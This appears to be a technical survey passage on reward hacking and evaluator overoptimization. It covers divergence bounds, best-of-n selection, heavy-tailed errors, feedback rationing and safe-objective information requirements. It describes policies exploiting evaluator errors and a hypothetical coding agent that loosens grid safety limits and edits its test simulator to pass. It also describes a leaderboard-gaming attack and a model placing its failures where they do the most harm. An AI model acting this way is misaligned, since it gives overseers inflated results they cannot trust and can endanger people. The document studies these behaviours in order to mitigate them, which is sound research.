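The Pinsker bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 2 nats, because overpayment can never change by more than $M$ anyway. Two nats is a small divergence. If the reference policy shows a behaviour with probability $q$, making that behaviour certain takes $\ln(1/q)$ nats. Two nats is therefore enough to make certain a behaviour that the reference policy shows 14% of the time, and 10 nats is enough for one it shows once in 22,000 times.

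### Choosing the best of several samples

The bound is easiest to calculate for *best-of-n* selection, in which the reference policy produces $n$ answers and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. Replace each score by its percentile $u$ among the reference policy's answers. Without ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single answer, and the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore

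$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Selection makes an answer more likely only if its percentile is above $u^* = n^{-1/(n-1)}$. The increases in probability above that point add up to a total variation distance of $u^* - (u^*)^n$. Mroueh proves that both formulas are still upper bounds under weaker conditions, including ties.

| Samples $n$ | KL (nats) | Limit from KL | Limit from total variation |
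|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 $M$ | 0.25 $M$ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 $M$ | 0.47 $M$ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 $M$ | 0.78 $M$ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.26 $M$ | 0.92 $M$ |

Each value in the last column is exact, meaning that some pattern of errors reaches it. With four samples, $u^*$ is 0.63. If the evaluator overrates every answer above the 63rd percentile by $M$ and makes no error below it, 37% of single answers are overrated, compared with 84% of answers selected from four.

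Most evaluators' errors don't follow such a harmful pattern. When the 0.9 grader picks from four of the stronger earlier model's programs, the chosen program almost always passes, and 90% of those that pass still work, so the overpayment stays at zero. If an evaluator is calibrated on the reference policy's answers, choosing by score alone can't create overpayment, however large $n$ is. Training can create it, because training can change which programs get the 0.9.

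Noisy scores are a more typical case. Suppose true value and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. The best of 16 answers scores 2.50 higher on average than a single answer. Half of that increase is true value and half is error, so the error rises by 1.25, below the limit of 1.92. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

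### What happened to true value in experiments

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller proxies learned to predict its preferences. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the change in gold reward fitted

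$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

At first, gold reward rises with the square root of the divergence, the fastest rise the light-tail theorem allows. The second term then slows and eventually reverses this rise. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy's score continues to rise.

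Gao and his co-authors found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the evaluator's knowledge comes from $m$ pairwise comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, then no policy can raise true reward by more than

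$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2pm)\}}.$$

The KL part follows from the same light-tail bound as before. The other part holds because $m$ comparisons involve at most $2m$ responses, of which about $2pm$ are suitable, and the data give no information about the rest. Even picking the best of $k$ normal draws raises the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. A policy that diverges further may still collect more reward, but the extra reward does not reflect better responses.

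In their tests, a 70-billion-parameter model served as the gold evaluator, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fit the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%, which is better than one would expect from a model that assumes similar responses are unrelated in quality.

Evaluators that write out a verdict show the same rise and fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of judge models and rated the stories with a larger gold judge. The ratings are Elo scores, which rank players by their results against each other, as in chess. With a judge that reasoned before answering, one policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy that learned from the untrained version of the same judge was rated 542 at that step.

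Reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's preferences on a fixed set of human-written stories more accurately than judges that answered immediately, yet the immediate judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on human-written stories evidently doesn't determine how much a policy can exploit it once the policy's own writing has changed. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The gold judge is itself a model, and its preferences match readers' votes on 79% of story pairs.

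### Errors with heavy tails

All of these limits assume that very large errors are extremely rare under the reference policy. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors, for any average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches at least that reward within that limit.

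The construction is simple. Take a high threshold $t$, and let $q(t)$ be the probability that the reference policy produces work with an error above it. Scale up all such work until it has a total probability of $c/t$, and scale everything else down to make room. A share $c/t$ of the work now has an error greater than $t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. The cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

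With heavy-tailed errors, $\ln(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the required divergence from the trusted policy shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. With normal errors, $\ln(1/q(t))$ grows like $t^2$, so the required divergence increases with the threshold. Exponential tails are the boundary between these cases, and the required divergence approaches a constant.

For example, let $q(t) = 1/t^3$ for errors above 1:

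| Threshold | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1 million | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 1 in $10^{27}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 150,000 |

If true value has light tails, the light-tail bound keeps it near the reference level as the divergence shrinks. All the additional reward then comes from the evaluator's errors. Kwa and colleagues named this outcome after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They think training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and divergence than to find these policies.

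They also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches extreme values, so they also searched directly for texts that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. There are more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, so no search can cover them all, but on this evidence the construction would not have worked on either model.

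Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent, both have light tails and true value has no upper limit, then a weak enough KL penalty leads to as much true value as one wants. Gao's falling curves contradict that prediction, probably because the errors are not independent of quality. Text may be bad for the same reason that it fools the evaluator. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling work can have a large error. Selecting for ever higher scores then favors middling work, so true value levels off.

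Capping the reward removes the heavy tail in the evaluator's scores, but it doesn't limit the damage that overrated work can do. Capping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

A language model's reference policy is usually a model trained to predict human text, so developers are trusting an imitation of people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that closeness to an imitation guarantees little about closeness to the original. Suppose people never do some harmful thing, but the imitation does it 1% of the time because its training data can't rule it out. The imitation is still good, only 0.01 nats away from people's behaviour. A policy that matches the imitation exactly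 is at zero distance from it but at an infinite distance from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives more weight to simpler ones. For each explanation that fits the data, there is a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some new kind of event occurs, and reward-seeking from then on. Both fit all data from before the event equally well, so if the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, the variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then seek reward, and this adds at most $\Delta$ bits (about $0.69\Delta$ nats) to its total divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour lasts.

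More demonstrations barely help, because the world keeps producing new events that are simple to describe. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Nobody can run such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on an ordinary language model, Mixtral. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent then took over the teacher's lines and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and 0.5 for an empty reply. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

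With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and every silent exchange earned a safe reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. Most of its divergence from the original model came in the first few replies, after which the original model was also likely to stay silent. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

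Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was less than 10 nats from the imitation but more than 10 from the human data. The experiment used only six agents, after they discarded one that had learned too little, and silence is a mild failure. The result is consistent with the Pinsker bound, which allows any change at 10 nats, and it shows that a policy can adopt a simple habit with little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent even more often, although its divergence per word was lower.

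Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance is a worse constraint than limiting KL divergence, even though total variation gives a tighter bound on how much an evaluator can over-reward a policy. Under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the trusted policy would never take them. A limit of 0.1 would let a policy spend a tenth of its time on something the trusted policy never does, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence rules that out completely.

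Their remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, a policy within a given KL distance of this cautious imitator is within the same distance of the demonstrator. How to approximate the imitator with a real model is an open question.

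### Chi-squared divergence and correlated rewards

KL divergence charges little for the construction of Kwa and colleagues because its price depends on the *logarithm* of how much more likely an output becomes. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, it is about $10^5$, $10^{12}$ and $10^{19}$, so the more extreme policies cost more, as they should. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a bound,

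$$O(\pi) - O(\pi_0) \le \sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. This requires a finite variance and nothing else about the tails. For the new policy and the stronger earlier model, it gives 0.33, almost as good as total variation. The price of the generality shows up in best-of-n selection, where $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. The bound then grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$, and for light-tailed errors the KL version, which grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, is far better.

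Laidlaw and colleagues use this divergence to guarantee a minimum of true value when the reward correlates with it under the reference policy. Measure reward and true value in standard deviations under that policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Reward is then $\rho$ times true value plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with true value. A policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

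$$\Delta V \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta R - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in the two averages. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the reference policy by the true standard. Training can aim for this directly by maximising reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher.

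Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. They consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. This time one writes true value as $\rho$ times reward plus an unseen part. The change in reward has already used up $(\Delta R)^2$ of the divergence, which leaves less room for the unseen part to get worse:

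$$\Delta V \ge \rho\,\Delta R - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta R)^2}.$$

The two earlier models in the grader example show both guarantees at work. Here the changes are back in the grader's units:

| Reference policy | Correlation | $\chi^2$ | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues | Actual change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger earlier model | 0.80 | 1.5 | −0.130 | −0.120 | −0.12 |
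| Weaker earlier model | 0.90 | 3.0 | +0.144 | +0.150 | +0.15 |

Both guarantees correctly certify the new policy as an improvement on the weaker model, and neither certifies it as an improvement on the stronger one. The second guarantee is exact only because a program here has three possible outcomes, so true value can differ from reward in only one way. The calculation also uses the share of broken programs among those that pass, which the grader doesn't know. A developer would have to compare the policies' full outputs, whose divergence can be much larger.

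Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In four of them they could apply it to the *states* a policy reaches as well as to its choice of action in each state. In a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two are the same. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
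|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the one it started from. In the glucose simulation, the reward counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the trusted policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the states the two policies reach detects this drift. Most of the improvement in this simulation came from comparing states, since a KL penalty on states and actions did nearly as well, at −48.9. In the tomato simulation, where standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered,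 the same KL penalty reached only 6.86, so the choice of divergence mattered too. For the chatbot, the advantage over KL was small.

These figures come from the penalty strength that gave the most *true* reward, but a developer couldn't normally measure true reward. Liu and colleagues make this objection and instead choose the correlation for their own method by worst-case reward. The chosen values range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's and remained competitive on true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. Over a wide range of levels, their policies' rewards had a higher average and a smaller spread than the earlier method's.

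Some of the advantage came simply from training one network longer. Both methods use a separate network to estimate how much more often a policy visits a state than the reference policy does. The original version trained this network too little, and the policy kept visiting states that the reference policy never reaches. A correlation measured under the reference policy doesn't cover such states, so the worst case there has no limit. Training the network longer also made the older method safer.

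### Limiting the pressure of selection

Best-of-n selection has a safeguard built in, because it can make no output more than $n$ times as likely as before. The average overestimate can therefore be at most $n$ times the reference policy's, whatever the tails look like. The first row of the heavy-tail table would need a factor of ten million. A modest $n$ can still do a lot of harm when the errors sit among the highest scores. Suppose true value equals the score's percentile, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless:

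| Samples $n$ | Average reward | Average true value | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

In this example, average true value is highest with four samples, and with sixteen it is lower than with no selection at all. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as the number of samples $n$ grows, average true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If it turns, it may rise and then fall, as here, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak can therefore be sure there isn't a higher one at a larger $n$.

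The theorem also covers *best-of-Poisson*, a method from the same paper that draws the number of samples at random. When scores are converted to percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for any policy with the same average score. Developers can therefore use it to approximate the result of KL-penalised training without training a model.

Another way to weaken selection is *soft best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the score's percentile. A $\lambda$ of zero ignores the scores, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best $\lambda$, the covariance between percentile and true value among the selected answers is zero, so a slightly higher score no longer predicts better work. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from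 a bound with two terms. Stronger selection increases both the possible gain in true reward and the harm from the proxy's errors, so an intermediate strength is best.

Khalaf and colleagues call this *hedging*, and their algorithm HedgeTune finds the right setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, hedged selection gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They then trained small reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a stronger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When those proxies led to reward hacking, hedging stopped selection at the peak of true reward. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

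The method needs true scores for the calibration sample, which come from a slower, more reliable evaluator. It can't correct for mistakes that this evaluator shares with the proxy.

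## How much must a policy know about the evaluator's mistakes?

Suppose a developer hires one grader at random from a large pool, and a policy can write its programs in several styles. Each grader overrates some styles by 0.2 and underrates the others by 0.2, and for every style, half the graders overrate it and half underrate it. If the policy settles on a style before the developer hires anyone, its expected gain from the grader's errors is zero, even if the style is nothing like the trusted policy's. A policy that first sees some of this grader's scores can look for a style the grader overrates and collect the extra 0.2 every time.

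In general, let $\phi_i$ be the evaluator's error on strategy $i$, and let $T$ be the strategy the policy ends up with. The expected overpayment is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_T] = \sum_i P(T=i)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid T=i].$$

If the choice is independent of the errors, conditioning on $T=i$ does not change the distribution of $\phi_i$, so each term is zero whenever the errors average to zero. An expected gain therefore requires some dependence between the choice and the errors, which mutual information measures.

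### From information to overpayment

In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, a paper on data analysis, Russo and Zou (2015) proved how large the gain can be. A developer who trains a policy for high reward suffers from the same winner's curse as an analyst who compares 2,000 genes with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation.

Let $\mu_i$ be the average error on strategy $i$, and suppose each error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, the light-tail condition from the KL bound. Write $\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid T=i] - \mu_i$ for the extra error one expects on strategy $i$ after learning that the policy chose it. Mutual information is an average of KL divergences, and looking at one error instead of all of them can only reduce a divergence, so

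$$I(T;\phi) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(T=i)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\phi_i \text{ given } T=i \,\big\|\, \phi_i\big).$$

By the earlier KL bound, each of these divergences is at least $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$. The mean of $\Delta_T^2$ is therefore at most $2\sigma^2 I(T;\phi)$. An average can't exceed the root mean square, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

If the errors average to zero, the left-hand side is the expected overpayment. To see how tight the limit is, suppose the errors are independent and normal, and the policy always picks the strategy with the largest error. Picking from $m$ strategies this way uses $\ln m$ nats of information.

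| Information | Strategies | Limit on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1.18 $\sigma$ | 0.56 $\sigma$ |
| 3 bits | 8 | 2.04 $\sigma$ | 1.42 $\sigma$ |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 3.72 $\sigma$ | 3.25 $\sigma$ |
| 20 bits | about a million | 5.27 $\sigma$ | 4.87 $\sigma$ |

The ratio of the two columns approaches 1 as the number of strategies grows.

A policy can also have a lot of information about the errors without gaining from it. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses the result of one test to decide which of many unrelated results to report. The choice depends entirely on the data, but the reported result is no more inflated than one picked at random. They also simulated a search among 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real effect. As the effect grew, the search selected that candidate more reliably, and both the information and the bias fell. By the same reasoning,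 if honest work clearly earns the highest reward, the evaluator's errors have little influence on which strategy training finds.

The bound is weak for a single judgement. In the styles example, $\sigma$ is 0.2, so one bit gives a limit of 0.24, which is more than the largest possible error. The bound becomes useful when the reward is an average over many independent judgements. For 10,000 tasks, where each task's error lies within a range of width 1, the scale $\sigma$ of the average error is at most 0.005. Ten bits limit the average gain to 0.019, and a gain of 0.1 would require at least 289 bits.

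Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, measure the information between the trained policy $W$ and the whole dataset $S$ of $n$ judged tasks. If $\sigma$ is now the scale for a single task, the policy's average score on those tasks exceeds its average on new tasks of the same kind by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(S;W)}.$$

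The data determine the errors, so a policy has at least as much information about the data as about the errors. This limit is therefore never tighter than Russo and Zou's, but it is often easier to calculate. Xu and Raginsky also extend the earlier result to infinitely many possible policies and bound the typical size of the difference in either direction, which adds only $\ln 2$ to the information.

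The information about the whole dataset can be infinite, as it is for an exact average of $n$ normally distributed measurements, even though that average shares only about $1/(2n)$ nats with each measurement. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) gives a version of the bound that uses the information about individual samples instead.

### Errors that anyone can predict

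The selection bound limits $\phi_T - \mu_T$ but not $\mu_T$ itself, which is the error one would expect on the chosen strategy without knowing anything about this particular evaluator.

In the earlier example, the tests miss one of two shortcuts, with equal probability. Both shortcuts produce worthless programs, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to any program that passes. A policy that picks a shortcut without knowing which one the tests miss gets an average undeserved reward of 0.5. With one bit of information, it can identify the missed shortcut and raise its undeserved reward to 1. This increase of 0.5 is within the bound, which is 0.59 because $\sigma$ is 0.5 here, but the bound does not limit the 0.5 that the policy gets without any information.

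If most graders in the pool overrate confident prose, a policy can gain reward by writing confidently before it has seen any scores. The relevant information is what the policy learns beyond its starting knowledge, and a language model starts out trained on a great deal of text about how people judge things, so it may easily predict errors that look random to a developer. A developer who treats such errors as random, with an average of zero, will set the limit on excess reward too low.

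### Rationing the feedback

A policy can't learn more about this evaluator's errors than the feedback contains. Russo and Zou prove that the information from successive rounds adds up, even if the policy uses each answer to decide what to try next. A developer can therefore limit in advance how much the policy can learn. For example, ten pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most ten bits of information.

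Noise stretches the budget. If the error is normal with variance $\sigma_1^2$ and the developer adds independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_2^2$ to the score, the score reveals at most

$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

nats about the error. With noise as large as the error, that is half a bit per score, so a policy needs at least 20 scores to learn ten bits. With noise three times as large, it needs at least 132. In their model, the inaccuracy of exact answers can grow like $\sqrt{k}$ over $k$ rounds. With a suitable, slowly increasing amount of noise, it grows only like $k^{1/4}$.

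*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits the feedback from a hidden test set. It compares a model's average score on the public training data with its average score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows, and so reveals only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

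The proof uses *differential privacy*, a property of algorithms whose output hardly depends on any single item of data. With high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of questions that exceed the threshold grows more slowly than the square of that size.

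Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes. A coin flip decided each label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. An analyst who used the hidden set in the ordinary way to help choose 500 attributes reported an accuracy of over 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the hidden set, and still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal. The experiment used a lower threshold than the proof requires, so it is evidence that the method works under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

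Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a margin $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. The whole history of $k$ answers is determined by when the improvements happened and what the new scores were, which takes at most

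$$\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta} \text{ bits}.$$

With a margin of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, this is 358 bits. If the hidden set has 10,000 tasks, the selection bound on the average inflation of the final submission's score is 0.11. A million submissions would raise the bound only to 0.14. A leaderboard that publishes every score exactly could reveal over 13,000 bits in the first thousand submissions, which would raise the bound to 0.68.

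The attack that Blum and Hardt use to test their leaderboard, the Ladder, needs no skill. A participant submits random answers, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The vote combines the small advantages of the sets that were kept. With 4,000 hidden labels, its score on an ordinary leaderboard rose far above its true accuracy of 50%. On the Ladder, the score was inflated no more than expected from picking the luckiest of the random guesses. The Ladder also ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest almost the same way as the official leaderboard. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so this result shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

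The limit applies to each participant separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant has $M$ accounts, the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $M$. Copies of one policy that share what they learn pose the same problem, unless the developer counts them as a single participant.

Neither Dwork and colleagues nor Blum and Hardt apply their method to reward hacking. Reinforcement learning would be a hard case because it depends on plentiful feedback. A million pass-or-fail rewards can contain a million bits, far too many for the selection bound to be useful with 10,000 tasks. The method is more promising for choosing among finished policies. A developer who uses the hidden tasks only to pick the best of 100 trained versions reveals at most 6.6 bits, which limits the inflation to 0.015.

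Both methods also protect only against luck in the choice of hidden tasks. If a shortcut wrongly passes the hidden tests as often as the visible ones, the two averages agree, and Thresholdout returns the inflated score.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count a different kind of information: how much an objective must contain about true value before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.

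In one example, a utility company tells a coding agent to reduce outages on an energy grid while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid this once someone noticed it, but it can't list every such loophole in advance.

The theorem compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. An agent that understands its environment and pursues an arbitrary goal is much worse, because it rearranges the world for no good purpose. The authors call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between these two levels. Let $b$ be the average true reward from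 competently pursuing an uninformed goal, plus half its standard deviation. A fixed objective that reaches the threshold must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, b\big)$$

bits about the true reward. Here the KL divergence is between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $b$. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome.

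For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL factor is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits.

A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose 1% of outcomes are good, and someone sorts all outcomes at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome that the objective ranks highest in that group. For this choice to be good half the time, the objective must rank a promising outcome first in every group. Raising the chance that the top-ranked outcome is good from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

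2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. A designer who taught the objective from scratch with pairwise comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, since each answer gives at most one bit. But any information about true value counts toward this total, including what a reward model learned from human writing before anyone trained it on comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. If many outcomes are safe, this takes far fewer bits than describing one completely. The KL factor would reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5 only if the baseline were about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$.

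### What happens if the objective can generalise

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

The paper's second theorem allows for some generalisation. It divides outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the highest attainability of a whole cell. The paper argues that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If every outcome in a cell is attainable exactly when the others are, and policies have predictable results, the cell is no more attainable than its members and the requirement is still 2.3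 million bits.

The answer changes completely if outcomes in the same cell are attainable independently of each other:

| Outcomes per cell | Attainability of a cell | Bits required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 |

The theorem therefore requires an enormous objective unless there is some broad class of good outcomes that a capable agent can almost always reach. "The power stays on and nobody gets hurt" may be such a class. Even then, a small objective isn't necessarily safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum and the designer still has to describe the class without loopholes.

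The proof also assumes that true reward is independent of what is attainable. That assumption is doubtful, since people presumably learned to want many things because those things were available.

### Weaker agents and later questions

A small amount of information can still help if the agent doesn't optimise too hard. Marklund and colleagues start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and penalise KL divergence from that starting point. They prove that for any positive number of bits, some objective with at most that much information improves on the starting point at some strength of optimisation. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

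In the proof, the objective is the true reward multiplied by a small factor, plus independent noise. As optimisation begins, true value rises at a rate equal to that factor times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If the factor is 0.1 and there are two equally likely starting policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, so the first unit of optimisation pressure adds only about 0.001 to true value. The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be too small to matter, and the designer still has to know when to stop.

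The paper's other suggestion is to keep updating the objective while the agent works. In the simple case with a million groups, if the designer waited until the agent found out which group was attainable, the designer would need to supply information about only that group, which takes as little as 2.33 bits. The agent would have to report its finding truthfully.

### Failures in chosen places

A low error rate is reassuring if the errors fall at random. Learning theory typically guarantees that a trained system succeeds on a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases and treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute points out that this assumption may fail for advanced AI. The worst case for safety is a model that can control which cases it fails on.

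Suppose a policy handles 10,000 tasks and fails on 1% of them. Ten of the tasks are worth 1,000 each, and the rest are worth 1 each. If the 100 failures fall at random, the expected loss is about 200. If the policy places them where they do the most harm, it fails on all ten valuable tasks and 90 ordinary ones, for a loss of 10,090, about 50 times as large at the same error rate. More generally, for a failure rate $\varepsilon$, random failures give an expected loss per task of $\varepsilon$ times the average task value. If the policy places the failures to do the most harm, the loss per task is $\varepsilon$ times the average value of the most valuable fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks.

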